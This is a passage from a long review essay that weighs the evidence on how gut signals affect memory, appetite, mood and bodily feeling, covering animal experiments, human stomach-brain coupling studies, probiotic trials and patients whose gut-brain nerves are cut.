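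The vagus also affects memory. In a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues that Otsuki and colleagues discuss, sugar and fat in the gut activated separate groups of neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for remembering places and events. The signals travelled through the vagus and influenced which nutrient the animals preferred and what they remembered about where they had eaten. In 2018, Andrea Suarez, Scott Kanoski and colleagues used a toxin to destroy the gut's vagal sensory neurons in rats, and the rats became worse at remembering locations and the settings in which they had seen objects.

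Electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve is a common but less specific method. Several teams have trained rats to fear a sound by pairing it with a shock, then stimulated the nerve while playing the sound without the shock. These rats stopped freezing sooner than unstimulated rats. But an electrode on the nerve in the neck also excites fibres from the heart, lungs and throat, as well as fibres running down to the organs, so these experiments don't show that a signal from the gut would do the same.

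As with a learned dislike of prawns, the memory in all these cases presumably forms in the brain, and the gut helps determine which events the brain stores.

### Microbes and anxiety tests

Some effects of microbes on behaviour are fairly well understood. In *A gut sense for a microbial pattern regulates feeding* (2025), Winston Liu, Diego Bohórquez and colleagues studied flagellin, the protein that forms the whip-like tails of many bacteria. Flagellin binds to a receptor called TLR5 on sensor cells in the mouse colon, which then release the hormone PYY and excite vagal neurons. Hungry mice ate less after the researchers put flagellin into their colons, and mice without TLR5 in the sensor cells ate more and gained more weight than other mice. Flagellin's effect on feeding did not depend on an immune response, and it occurred even in germ-free mice.

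The vagal part of this route has to be reconciled with the anatomy that Spencer and colleagues reported. They found vagal fibres in the colons of fewer than half of their mice, and none in the last 30 millimetres before the anus, though they traced only one of the two vagus nerves. PYY could still reach more distant vagal endings by diffusion or through the blood.

Claims that microbes alter mood are less secure. In 2004 Nobuyuki Sudo and colleagues found that germ-free mice released more stress hormone than ordinary mice when confined in a tube, and that giving them a single species of bacterium corrected the excess. Later studies found that germ-free mice of some strains behaved less anxiously than normal, while germ-free rats of a nervous strain behaved more anxiously. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the animal and what the researchers measure.

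To test whether the vagus carries such effects, other teams have given bacteria to animals after cutting the nerve. In a 2011 experiment, mice fed *Lactobacillus rhamnosus* spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, which researchers interpret as reduced anxiety. The effect disappeared in mice whose vagus nerves had been cut below the diaphragm. *Bifidobacterium longum* gave a similar result in mice with inflamed colons. In a 2023 study, microbes transferred from stressed mice produced depression-like behaviour in the recipients only if the vagus was intact.

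These experiments would be more convincing if the vagus had a consistent effect by itself. Otsuki and colleagues collect the results in animals without a disease or chronic stress:

| What researchers did | Anxiety-like behaviour |
|---|---|
| Cut the vagal sensory fibres from the abdomen | Less |
| Killed the gut's vagal sensory neurons with a toxin | Less, though in females on only one test |
| Cut the vagus in the neck | More |
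| Stimulated the vagus electrically | Less |
| Switched on vagal neurons from the stomach and duodenum | More |

The first, second and last rows all suggest that vagal signals from the gut make a rodent more cautious. The other two involve fibres from many organs. If cutting the gut's vagal fibres is enough to calm an animal, a calming bacterium may have little left to add, so its effect could disappear after the cut even if it never acted through the vagus. Cutting the nerve also severs fibres that carry signals from the brain to the gut, which changes how the stomach works and how the animal eats.

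The behavioural tests are ambiguous too. In the open field test, a mouse that keeps to the walls counts as anxious, but it may be in pain, sick or just less active. Otsuki and colleagues write of "affective-like behavior" because the tests don't measure emotional experience.

Germ-free animals also grow up with an abnormal immune system, gut lining and metabolism, so any difference in behaviour may come from how they developed rather than from signals that microbes are sending now. Experiments that transfer human microbes into rodents avoid part of this problem, but their success rate is suspiciously high. In 2020 Jens Walter and colleagues found that 36 of 38 such studies, covering many diseases, reported that some feature of the disease had passed to the animals. It is implausible that microbes help cause nearly every disease tested, so weak designs or selective publication probably explain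 many of the positive results.

### Signals that begin in enteric neurons

Enteric neurons also receive information about food. Fung, Venneman and colleagues (2025), in *Nutrients activate distinct patterns of small-intestinal enteric neurons*, applied nutrients to the lining of mouse intestine and imaged the neurons in the wall. Different nutrients activated different groups of neurons, mainly through serotonin from the lining. Some signals reached the myenteric plexus first and then travelled back to the submucosal plexus, which is closer to the food. Enteric neurons and the vagus thus both receive information from the lining, and the brain can detect sugar without signals from enteric neurons.

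Enteric neurons do sometimes affect the brain, though. Millett and colleagues found types that influence how much a mouse eats. *Differential control of intestine function by genetically defined enteric neurons* reports that some groups of enteric neurons, when manipulated in mice, changed food intake through the spinal sensory nerves, which is a possible route for such effects. *Gut–Brain Axis and Bile Acid Signaling* reports that hormones can also excite vagal and spinal fibres through nearby enteric neurons.

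Otsuki and colleagues describe what is probably the most relevant experiment to feeling, which Wang and colleagues published in *Neuron* in 2026. Wang's team used light to activate enteric neurons that make acetylcholine in the lower colon of mice. The mice hunched their backs, as mice in pain often do, and the signal travelled through the spinal sensory neurons. But in the step-down test, which measures how readily a mouse leaves a platform, only mice with inflamed colons showed aversion.

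An animal could hunch by reflex, whereas avoidance suggests that its brain has treated the event as bad. In healthy mice, activity in these enteric neurons was enough to produce a defensive posture but perhaps not an unpleasant experience. Inflammation may have changed the enteric neurons, but it also sensitises the spinal nerves and spinal cord, so it isn't clear where the extra unpleasantness came from.

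In one study of mice with colitis, a drug that inhibits enteric glia reduced anxiety-like and depression-like behaviour. It also reduced the inflammation, so the mice may have behaved differently because their guts were less sore.

Buchanan and Wolfson (2026), in *Interoception*, ask whether some interoceptive signals could originate in enteric neurons. The usual view is that spinal sensory neurons detect events in the colon directly. Switching on enteric neurons with light shows that they can excite the spinal neurons, but not that they do when the colon stretches naturally. Some of the enteric neurons that make acetylcholine also contract the muscle, and a strong contraction could excite the spinal endings by squeezing them. A better test would be to silence the enteric neurons, hold the muscle still and stretch the colon. If the spinal neurons then responded much less than usual, enteric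 neurons would be the first sensors for at least part of the signal.

That would give the ENS a larger role under the causal reading of the contributory thesis. Its role in gut pain would resemble the retina's role in sight. The retina detects light and does a good deal of processing before any signal reaches the brain, but few people think it sees anything by itself.

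## Human experiments on gut sensation, mood and appetite

Human experiments are the most direct test of the causal reading of the contributory thesis, that gut signals change what the person feels. People can describe how a stimulus feels, whereas researchers can only watch whether a mouse approaches or avoids it. But human experiments offer less control, because researchers can't switch one type of gut neuron on and off in people. Instead, they stretch or shake the gut, give drugs or bacteria, or look for correlations.

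### Stretching and shaking the gut

In the oldest method, a doctor passes a balloon into the oesophagus, stomach, colon or rectum and inflates it in steps, and the person says when they first feel it and when it hurts. Brain scans show that the stretch activates the somatosensory cortex, which maps touch on the body, and the insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals from the internal organs. *Detection of residual consciousness using EEG indicators related to rectal perception* also lists the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to many kinds of pain. Having a tube inserted is itself unpleasant, and *Gastrointestinal Interoception in Eating Disorders* notes that the procedure may cause extra distress in patients who already worry about their bodies, which would confuse the results.

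The brain also responds to some stretching of the gut that the person doesn't feel. In 2002 Mark Kern and Reza Shaker stretched volunteers' rectums too gently for them to notice, and brain scans still showed activity in the cortex.

Mayeli, Al Zoubi and colleagues (2023), in *Parieto-occipital ERP indicators of gut mechanosensation in humans*, replaced the balloon with a vibrating capsule. Forty healthy adults each swallowed one after a three-hour fast. Over the next half hour, the capsule vibrated about 60 times at a standard strength and 60 times at a higher strength, for three seconds each time. The volunteers held down a button whenever they felt it vibrate. To discourage guessing, the researchers told them they might have swallowed a capsule that never vibrated.

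| | Standard vibration | Stronger vibration |
|---|---|---|
| People who detected it better than chance | 35 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average accuracy score | 2.49 | 2.84 |
| Average time to press the button | 1.06 seconds | 0.74 seconds |

The accuracy score rises with correct presses and falls with presses made when the capsule was still, so it isn't the percentage of vibrations that people felt. X-rays of ten people showed that about 80 per cent of vibrations would have occurred in the stomach or the duodenum.

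When people detected a vibration, electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow wave over the back of the head. The wave began about 0.4 seconds after the vibration, peaked at 0.6 seconds and was larger for stronger vibrations. When people missed a vibration, there was no clear wave. People with larger waves tended to be more accurate (a correlation of about 0.36). A second experiment on 21 women and girls gave similar results.

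The wave may not be specific to the gut. Mayeli and colleagues note that it resembles a brain response that appears when people recognise any kind of stimulus. Painful stretches or shocks to the gut produce a much earlier response, usually over within 0.3 seconds. So the slow wave could mark the moment when a person notices the vibration. The wave was absent after missed vibrations, but their signals could still have reached the brain, because scalp electrodes pick up little from deep regions such as the insula. The vibrations may also have spread to the diaphragm and lungs.

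Even people who were concentrating on their stomachs missed some of the vibrations. One of the 40 volunteers and four of the 21 in the second experiment felt none of the standard ones. People who aren't concentrating may notice even less. In a trial of the same capsule for constipation, up to 9 per cent of patients with working capsules reported vibrations, compared with up to 12.5 per cent of those with sham capsules. Those vibrations were in the colon, and the patients reported them later in diaries, so the two studies aren't closely comparable.

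The gut's ordinary activity is even harder to feel. The stomach's electrical rhythm repeats about every 20 seconds, and most people never notice it.

### The stomach's rhythm in the brain

Electrodes on the skin of the abdomen can pick up this rhythm, a method called electrogastrography. Researchers can record it while a person lies in a brain scanner and look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls in step with it. The usual measure compares the phase of the two signals, θ, which is how far each has got through its current cycle:

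coupling = | average of e^(*i*(θ<sub>stomach</sub> − θ<sub>brain</sub>)) |

The phase difference at each moment can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face. If the brain region always lags the stomach by the same amount, the arrows all point the same way and their average also has a length of 1. If the lag keeps changing, the arrows largely cancel out and the average length is close to 0. Some coupling appears by chance, so researchers also shift the stomach recording in time, recalculate the value and subtract the result from the original.

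Rebollo, Devauchelle and colleagues (2018), in *Stomach-brain synchrony reveals a novel, delayed-connectivity resting-state network in humans*, scanned 30 people at rest and found 12 brain regions whose activity was coupled to the stomach's rhythm, including parts of the cortex that map touch, movement and the sight of bodies. The stomach's rhythm shared 12 to 17 per cent of its variance with activity in these regions. The average effect size was large (Cohen's *d* = 1.19), but it is probably an overestimate because the team calculated it only for regions they had already selected for strong coupling.

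The finding has partly replicated. Levakov, Ganor and Avidan (2023), in *Reliability and validity of brain‐gastric phase synchronization*, scanned 43 people and at first found coupling in 19.9 per cent of the brain's grey matter, but only 1.2 per cent remained after they removed signals caused by head movement and other noise. The remaining areas overlapped with the original map slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.035 on a scale where 1 means identical maps, or 0.114 with less strict cleaning. They also reanalysed repeated scans of one man from Choe, Tang and colleagues (2021), *Phase-locking of resting-state brain networks with the gastric basal electrical rhythm*. His brain was also coupled to his stomach, but in a pattern with no detectable similarity to the original map.

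More recently, *A multiverse analysis of stomach-brain coupling in humans* applied 1,728 combinations of analysis choices to scalp recordings. Coupling appeared fairly consistently at the group level but varied greatly between individuals.

Some evidence suggests that the coupling is causal. Levakov and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating a branch of the vagus nerve at the ear increased the coupling, and cutting the vagus reduces it in rats. *Cardiac, respiratory, and gastric rhythms independently modulate motor corticospinal excitability in humans* (2025) reports that the stomach's rhythm affects how readily signals from the brain reach the muscles. However, pacemaker cells generate the stomach's rhythm, so coupling with it doesn't show that the brain receives anything computed by enteric neurons.

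### Coupling and mental health

Banellis, Rebollo and colleagues (2024), in *Stomach-brain coupling indexes a dimensional signature of mental health*, asked whether the strength of coupling is related to how people feel. They measured it in 243 people, 199 of whom had also completed questionnaires that gave 37 scores for traits such as anxiety, depression and well-being. They then searched for the combination of scores that best matched the strength of coupling across a combination of brain regions. People with more anxiety, depression and stress had stronger coupling in regions involved in attention and control.

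The correlation between coupling and mental health was 0.886 in the 120 people whose data the computer searched. Most of that was overfitting, because a search through 37 scores and 209 brain regions will always find some good match. In the other 79 people the correlation was 0.323, so coupling accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in mental health.

Earlier studies had found no such link. Rebollo and colleagues saw no overall link with trait anxiety (a general tendency to be anxious), and *The Sensory and Motor Components of the Cortical Hierarchy*, a study of 63 people, found substantial evidence against a link with state anxiety (how anxious someone feels at the time). Banellis and colleagues suggest that their larger sample and whole-brain method made their study more sensitive.

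A more serious worry is that coupling may not be a stable trait. When Levakov and colleagues compared two scans of each of 23 people, coupling in the first scan did not predict coupling in the second (a correlation of −0.14). By contrast, the frequency of a person's stomach rhythm correlated at 0.74 between recordings made months apart. Unreliable measurements limit how strongly two things can appear to correlate:

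highest observable correlation = √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

With only 23 people, the true reliability of coupling could be as high as about 0.29. At that reliability, the highest observable correlation would be 0.54, even with perfectly reliable questionnaires. An observed correlation of 0.323 would then imply a true one of about 0.6, which would be remarkably strong for a biological measure of mental health. The pattern across 209 regions may be more stable than the overall average that Levakov and colleagues tested, but another laboratory needs to repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

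The result also does not show that the stomach affects mood. Aarhus University's *The 'stomach’s brain’ is more in sync with the mind* describes the study as cross-sectional, meaning it measured everyone at one time, so distress could just as well change the coupling between stomach and brain. The strength and frequency of the stomach's own rhythm had no significant link with mental health. Distressed people's stomachs seemed to behave normally, and a difference in their brains would explain the result at least as well as a difference in their stomachs.

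### Emotion and the stomach

Emotions accompany changes in the stomach. *Ingestible pills reveal gastric correlates of emotions* describes a swallowed capsule that records acidity, pressure and temperature. In an earlier experiment by the same team, volunteers had the illusion of inhabiting a virtual breathing body, and the readings varied with their sense of where their body was, whether they controlled it and whether they felt detached from it. But correlations like this can't show whether the stomach shapes a feeling or reacts to it.

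In 2021 Camilla Nord and colleagues gave 25 volunteers either a placebo or domperidone, a drug that steadies the stomach's rhythm and hardly enters the brain. People usually look away from disgusting pictures. After a stage in which the researchers paid them to look, volunteers on domperidone avoided the pictures less than volunteers on placebo did. This suggests that the state of the stomach contributes to disgust. But domperidone also acts on the area postrema, a small part of the brainstem that lies outside the blood-brain barrier and can trigger nausea, and this could also explain the result.

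The wider literature on disgust and the stomach is weak. *Review of the gastric physiology of disgust* predicts that the reported effects will shrink in larger studies, and cites a ginger trial in which a non-significant result was treated as real. *How emotions are reflected in gastric myoelectrical activity* notes that many experiments compare one emotion with a neutral state. This comparison can't show whether a change in the stomach is specific to disgust or happens whenever someone is upset.

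### Probiotics and faecal transplants

Trials that change a person's gut bacteria could show that the gut affects mood, since the treatment starts in the gut and a placebo can control for expectation. The first results were discouraging. In 2017 John Kelly and colleagues gave 29 healthy men the strain of *Lactobacillus rhamnosus* that had reduced anxiety-like behaviour in mice, but it did no better than a placebo on measures of stress. Another trial that year tested two other bacteria in 79 people with low mood and also found no benefit.

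The results of later trials in patients look much better. In 2025 Asad and colleagues pooled 23 randomised trials of probiotics and prebiotics, covering 1,401 patients diagnosed with depression or anxiety. Compared with the control treatment, probiotics reduced symptoms of depression by 0.96 standard deviations and symptoms of anxiety by 0.59.

These effects are suspiciously large. Across more than 500 trials, antidepressants beat placebo by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so probiotics would have to be three times as effective as the standard drugs. More likely, small trials with exciting results were easier to publish, and some patients guessed which treatment they had received. The trials also used different bacteria, so the average effect is a poor guide to any one product. A modest benefit for some patients is still plausible.

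There is less evidence on faecal transplants, which move a donor's gut microbes into a patient. A 2025 meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials, with just under 700 participants, found an even larger reduction in depressive symptoms, about 1.2 standard deviations. But many participants had irritable bowel syndrome or another illness, and their mood may have improved because their bowels did. That would still be an effect of the gut on mood, through the relief of feeling less ill. The first placebo-controlled trial in people with major depression had only 15 participants and mainly tested whether a larger trial was feasible.

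Autism research shows how far claims about the microbiome can go beyond the evidence. In 2025 Kevin Mitchell, Darren Dahly and Dorothy Bishop reviewed the field in *Neuron* and found no good evidence that the microbiome causes autism. They examined three kinds of study, which are also the basis for most claims about mood.

The first kind of study compares the gut bacteria of autistic and non-autistic people. Most of these studies are small, and their findings conflict. Differences in bacteria that result from autism can also be mistaken for a cause of it. In a study of 247 children published in 2021, autistic children tended to eat a narrower range of foods, and their diet explained most of the difference in their bacteria.

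In the second kind of study, mice receive microbes from autistic people. The mice's behaviour may have little to do with autism, and when dozens of mice share a few human donors, their results aren't independent. The third kind is the clinical trial. One of the best-known trials of faecal transplants treated 18 autistic children and had no control group, so it couldn't distinguish the effects of the treatment from those of the parents' expectations or the passage of time.

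The trials of probiotics for depression are better than this because most are randomised and use placebos, but Mitchell and colleagues' criticisms of small samples and flexible analysis apply to many of them.

### Irritable bowel syndrome

Hasler also points to three clinical observations that he thinks are hard to reconcile with the view of the gut as a reflex machine. The obvious alternative is a brain-only explanation, in which the brain produces the symptom or the change in mood without needing any particular signal from the gut.

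Irritable bowel syndrome causes recurrent abdominal pain and changes in bowel habit without any visible damage to the gut. Hasler regards it as a disorder of the gut's own "interoceptive inference", and notes that patients respond well to cognitive behavioural therapy and gut-directed hypnotherapy. In gut-directed hypnotherapy, a therapist hypnotises the patient and suggests, for example, that the bowel is calm and comfortable.

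Hypnotherapy seems to work. A Dutch trial published in 2019 assigned 354 patients to one of three treatments. After three months, 41 per cent of those given individual hypnotherapy, 33 per cent of those given group hypnotherapy and 17 per cent of those given supportive education reported adequate relief. The patients knew which treatment they were getting, so expectation probably explains some of the difference.

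A brain-only account explains the effects of hypnotherapy at least as well as Hasler's does. The therapist talks to the person, and the words can affect the gut only through the brain. Hypnotherapy might calm the gut or change how the brain interprets the same signals from it.

People with irritable bowel syndrome may feel more pain in balloon tests because their gut is more sensitive, or they may be readier to call a sensation painful. In a 1973 study, inflating a balloon in the lower colon to 60 millilitres hurt 55 per cent of patients with the syndrome and 6 per cent of other people. In 2007, however, Spencer Dorn and colleagues found that patients were no better than healthy volunteers at telling weaker stretches from stronger ones, but were readier to call a stretch painful.

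The brain-only account can't explain the whole syndrome, though. In two large trials of rifaximin, an antibiotic that barely leaves the gut, 41 per cent of patients on the drug had adequate relief, compared with 32 per cent on placebo. In 2021 researchers in Leuven injected small amounts of common foods into the lining of the lower bowel. All 12 patients with irritable bowel syndrome had local swelling in response to at least one food, but only two of eight healthy volunteers did. At least some patients therefore have something unusual happening in the gut wall, and treating the gut can change how they feel. Immune cells and bacteria could be responsible, so these findings are better evidence for the causal reading than for faulty inference by enteric neurons.

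### GLP-1 drugs

Drugs such as semaglutide activate the receptors for the gut hormone GLP-1 and greatly reduce appetite. Hasler writes that these drugs depend on signals in the vagus nerve and also change mood, anxiety and compulsive behaviour, so the gut must be sending the brain more than information about how much food has arrived.

Patients usually inject GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide under the skin, and the blood carries them to the brain. Natural GLP-1 breaks down within minutes, while semaglutide lasts for about a week and can act directly on the area postrema and parts of the hypothalamus. In mice, the related drug liraglutide needs GLP-1 receptors in the brain to suppress appetite, but not those on the vagus nerve. The drugs also slow the emptying of the stomach, which may add to the feeling of fullness, especially early in treatment. Still, direct action on the brain explains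 most of the loss of appetite, and explains it better than signals from the gut do.

The effects on mood are less clear than Hasler implies. A 2025 meta-analysis by Pierret and colleagues covered 80 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. On average, GLP-1 drugs neither improved nor worsened depressive symptoms compared with placebo. They did reduce emotional eating and improve quality of life, but less interest in food and a lower weight could explain both.

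*I sync, therefore I am* describes a study in which the connections between certain brain regions predicted how much weight people would later lose. Those regions overlapped with the ones coupled to the stomach, which suggests a link between this coupling and appetite but doesn't show that a signal from the stomach controlled what anyone ate.

### Nausea after psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs often cause nausea. According to Hasler, people get nauseous when they swallow psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms) or ayahuasca (a South American brew), but the nausea largely disappears when the drug is injected into a vein. He finds this "hard to reconcile with the gut as a mere conduit".

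The study he cites does not test this claim. Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2012) gave ten healthy volunteers in a brain scanner 2 milligrams of intravenous psilocybin on one day and a saline placebo on another. The volunteers saw written reminders of happy events in their lives and tried to relive them. Psilocybin made the memories more vivid and increased activity in visual and other sensory areas. Nobody took the drug by mouth, so the experiment could not compare nausea between oral and intravenous doses.

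If psychedelics cause more nausea when swallowed than when injected, the difference could have several causes. Intravenous psilocybin wears off much sooner than a swallowed dose, and the doses aren't always equivalent. Mushrooms and ayahuasca contain other substances that can upset the stomach. A drug in the blood can also reach the area postrema, a brainstem region that can trigger vomiting, and some people feel sick after intravenous DMT, the main psychedelic in ayahuasca. For now, a brain-only account explains the nausea about as well as a gut account. A fair test would be to give volunteers pure psilocybin by mouth on one day and by slow infusion on another, with matched blood levels, and ask how sick they feel each time without their knowing which dose is active.

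Even a clear difference would not support Hasler's conclusion. If a swallowed drug excites sensors in the gut lining and those sensors signal the brain, people will feel sicker when the drug passes through the gut, even if the gut only relays signals to the brain.

### Food through a tube

Researchers can also put nutrients straight into the stomach or intestine through a thin tube, so that people can't taste them or know what they are. Fat infused into the small intestine makes people less hungry than salt water does, and they eat less at their next meal. Expectation alone can't explain this difference, because only what enters the gut changes.

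In 2011 Lukas Van Oudenhove and colleagues studied mood by infusing either a fatty acid or salt water into the stomachs of 12 healthy volunteers, then making them sad with gloomy music and pictures of sad faces. The volunteers felt less sad with the fatty acid than with salt water, and their brains responded less to the sad material. The fatty acid probably acted through gut hormones, the vagus nerve or both, and either route would mean that a signal from the gut affected mood.

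The study of sadness tested only twelve people, so its result needs a much larger replication. The effect on hunger is far better established, as are the feelings people report when a balloon stretches the gut. A causal role for the gut is therefore well supported for bodily sensations and appetite. It is plausible for mood in general, but the human evidence is still thin, and most of the larger claims about bacteria and stomach rhythms go beyond it.

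## Patients whose gut and brain are cut off from each other

Some patients lose most of the nerves between the gut and the brain, or a large part of the gut itself. They are the best available test of the constitutive reading of the contributory thesis, on which gut activity is part of the person's experience and not just a cause of it. If that reading is right, losing that activity should remove part of the experience. The test is rough because none of these conditions removes every link between the two organs.

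| Condition | What is cut or missing | What still links gut and brain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete injury high in the spinal cord | Signals through the spinal nerves | Vagus nerve, hormones |
| Vagotomy (surgical cutting of the vagus) | Some or all of the gut's vagal fibres | Spinal nerves, hormones |
| Intestinal transplant | All outside nerves of the new bowel | Hormones, and the nerves of the patient's own remaining gut |
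| Hirschsprung disease | Enteric neurons in one stretch of bowel | Outside nerves, hormones |
| Removal of most of the small intestine | The bowel and its neurons | Nerves and hormones of what remains |

### High spinal cord injury

The vagus nerve leaves the skull without entering the spinal cord, so it survives even a complete cord injury high in the neck. The person loses the signals that travel through the cord, and with them feeling and movement in most of the body. The intestine still digests food and moves it along, though the colon usually slows down and the person can't feel or control defecation normally.

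Crawford and Frankel (1971), in *Abdominal 'visceral' sensation in human tetraplegia*, asked 66 patients with spinal injuries in the neck and 23 with injuries much lower down how hunger, dread and nausea in the abdomen compared with what they remembered from before their accidents. The changes the patients described suggested that the vagus carries these feelings and the sympathetic nerves do not. *Gastrointestinal Contributions to the Postprandial Experience* argues instead that conscious sensation from the gut travels through the spinal nerves. Both could be partly right if the spinal nerves mainly carry pain and strong stretch, while the vagus mainly carries hunger and nausea.

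One recent case is harder to explain. *Recovery of appetite after using a direct weight-bearing exoskeleton for walking* (Vieira de Melo, Utiyama and colleagues, 2025) describes a 30-year-old man with a complete spinal cord injury at mid-back level. For a year he felt no hunger and ate three small meals a day because he knew he had to, though he never complained about it. During his second session of walking in a motorised exoskeleton, he suddenly felt hungry and stopped to eat a hamburger.

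The team suggests that walking improved the signals from his organs, but accepts that his better mood could explain the change. Two sessions are far too few for nerves to regrow. His vagus was presumably intact all year, so having the nerve was not enough to make him hungry. *Upper gastrointestinal dysmotility after spinal cord injury* (Holmes, 2012) raises the possibility that the vagus becomes less sensitive after a spinal injury. If so, these patients may receive less from the gut than we would expect from the anatomy.

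### Emotion and body awareness after spinal injury

In the 1880s the psychologist William James argued that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body, so without the racing heart and sinking stomach we would not feel fear. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected that animals behaved just as emotionally after he had removed their sympathetic nerves. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* treats this as a serious problem for James's theory and describes the results from people with spinal injuries as mixed.

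The best-known of those results supports James. Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, interviewed 26 men with spinal injuries. He was paraplegic himself and knew them all well. They reported less anger, fear and sexual excitement than before their injuries, but more sentimentality. In a later Dutch study, however, patients said their emotions had become stronger overall. Both studies relied on people's memories of how they used to feel, and paralysis changes a person's life in many ways that could affect their emotions.

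Newer experiments rely less on memory. In one by Pistoia and colleagues, people with complete spinal cord injuries recognised emotional faces as well as other people did, but had trouble rating their own response to frightening and angry scenes (discussed in Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016, *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*). *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* reports less anxiety and weaker emotions after injuries high on the spinal cord, and links the strength of emotion to how well patients sense their heartbeat.

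Spinal injury can also change how people experience their bodies. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012) found that 30 patients scored higher than 16 healthy people on a questionnaire about depersonalisation, the feeling of being detached from oneself or one's body. *Rebuilding Body–Brain Interaction from the Vagal Network in Spinal Cord Injuries* lists "a deaf sensation in the abdomen" among patients' symptoms.

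None of these studies isolates the gut, because a spinal injury also removes touch and the sense of where the limbs are, and a high one disrupts control of the heart and sweating. Someone who can't feel their legs could feel detached from their body for that reason alone. The abilities patients keep are much clearer. *Synchrony in neural and visceral systems* points out that a person whose spinal cord is severed at the very top of the neck can still see, hear, think and feel emotion.

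### Cutting the vagus nerve

From the 1940s, surgeons treated stomach ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve, because it stimulates the stomach to make acid. In a truncal vagotomy, they cut both main trunks, and with them most of the vagal fibres of the stomach and intestine. The stomach could then empty too slowly, so they often widened its outlet as well. Drugs have since made vagotomy rare.

Many patients stop feeling hungry after their vagus nerve is cut. *Vagotomy for treatment of severe obesity* (1978) describes three women who reported no hunger at all after the operation. They ate less without being told to, and lost between 10 and 19 kilograms in four to six months. *Truncal vagotomy without drainage* (2015) followed 49 patients who had the nerve cut while surgeons fitted a weight-loss band around the stomach. After an average of 5.6 years, all but one had lost their hunger, and their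 stomachs had stopped rumbling. Only one had slow stomach emptying, and it was mild, so the gut still worked well without the nerve.

The band may account for some of the lost hunger, since bands reduce appetite by themselves. In a trial of banding with and without vagotomy, every vagotomy patient reported an absence of hunger, but they lost only slightly more of their excess weight than patients who had only the band (38 per cent against 36 per cent). Cutting the vagus also changes how the stomach works, as the animal experiments showed and the end of the rumbling suggests, and this change could itself reduce hunger.

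Vagotomy may also reduce nausea. In *Predominant role of gut-vagus-brain neuronal pathway in postoperative nausea and vomiting*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) followed 3,223 surgical patients for a day after their operations. Nausea or vomiting affected 11.9 per cent of those whose operation cut the vagus and 28.7 per cent of the rest. After adjustment for sex, inhaled anaesthetics and opioid painkillers, the odds were still about 70 per cent lower in the vagotomy group.

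But the two groups had different operations. Surgeons cut the nerve when removing the oesophagus or stomach, and left it intact when operating on the colon, liver or lung. Nausea or vomiting affected 13.5 per cent of the stomach patients and 23 per cent of the colon patients, a smaller gap than the one between the two groups overall. Removing most of the stomach could itself reduce nausea, since an irritated stomach can cause it. The result fits the other evidence that the vagus carries signals that cause nausea, but it is not strong evidence on its own.

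Effects on mood are even harder to interpret. *Gut-Brain Axis* mentions unexplained fatigue and changes in taste after vagotomy, and a historical study in which 43 per cent of patients had psychiatric symptoms after losing part of the stomach. *Incidence of adverse mental health outcomes after sleeve gastrectomy* notes that people who have had part of the stomach removed for ulcers also have higher rates of suicide and alcohol-use disorder. A missing nerve signal is only one of several possible causes. Heavy drinkers may have been more likely to need the operation, and some stomach operations make alcohol enter the blood faster.

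### Feelings from a missing organ

People usually eat less after their vagus nerve is cut, even though the nerve's stretch sensors help to make them feel full. Gautron (2021), in *The Phantom Satiation Hypothesis of Bariatric Surgery*, compares this to a phantom limb, the feeling many amputees have that a lost arm or leg is still there. He proposes that brain areas that used to receive signals from the stomach start responding to the oesophagus and the lower intestine, so food passing through those parts feels like a full stomach.

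Gautron calls the idea speculative, and there are simpler explanations. Gut hormones and signals from spinal nerves still reach the brain, and *NTS Neural Subtypes and Satiety Pathways* points out that surgeons don't always cut every vagal fibre. The stomach may also empty more slowly or become uncomfortable sooner.

The evidence for phantom sensations is better elsewhere in the gut. Gautron cites patients who sometimes feel that they are defecating after surgeons have removed their rectum, and others who still had ulcer symptoms after losing their stomach. Damaged nerve endings near the wound may trigger some of these feelings, but the missing organ's neurons can't be involved.

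### Transplanted, missing and shortened bowel

A surgeon who transplants an intestine connects its blood vessels but not its nerves, so the donor's ENS has to run the bowel in another person's body. Pathologists who examined two human grafts that had failed after 8 and 22 months found enteric neurons in their usual arrangement, though at a lower density, and no sign that nerves had grown in from outside. *In situ neural isolation of the entire canine upper gut* describes seven dogs in which surgeons cut every nerve to the stomach and small intestine but left the organs in place. The normal fasting cycle of contractions continued when the dogs were awake.

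There is little evidence about what recipients feel from the graft because recipients are few and often very ill. According to *An exploratory in vitro co-culture of enteric neurons and smooth muscle cells*, recipients reject more than 60 per cent of grafts within five years, and only 56 per cent of patients survive that long. Appetite is a poor measure of the graft's influence because most recipients still have their own stomach. Eating also depends on learning, so children who have had little experience of food may refuse to eat even after a transplant.

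In Hirschsprung disease, nerves from outside the gut reach the affected section of bowel, but the enteric neurons there are missing. Doctors can test for this by inflating a small balloon in the baby's rectum, which normally causes enteric neurons to relax the inner ring of muscle at the anus. In babies with the disease, the ring stays closed. These babies still wake, cry and feed, and nobody regards them as less conscious than other babies.

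This is weak evidence about the contributory thesis, because most of the gut is usually normal and surgeons remove the affected part before the child can talk. A new treatment might eventually allow a better comparison. *In Vivo Transplantation of Enteric Neural Crest Cells into Mouse Gut* reports that transplanted precursor cells settled in the intestines of mice, including sections without neurons. If this worked in an older patient, that patient could say whether the bowel felt different once it had neurons.

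People who lose most of the small intestine to disease or injury may need intravenous feeding for the rest of their lives. They have probably lost tens of millions of enteric neurons, yet they can think, talk and describe their feelings. Gautron notes that people fed through a vein often miss the fullness that comes with eating. But these patients don't swallow, taste or fill their stomachs when they are fed, so the missing neurons aren't necessarily the reason.

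### Anaesthesia and brain death

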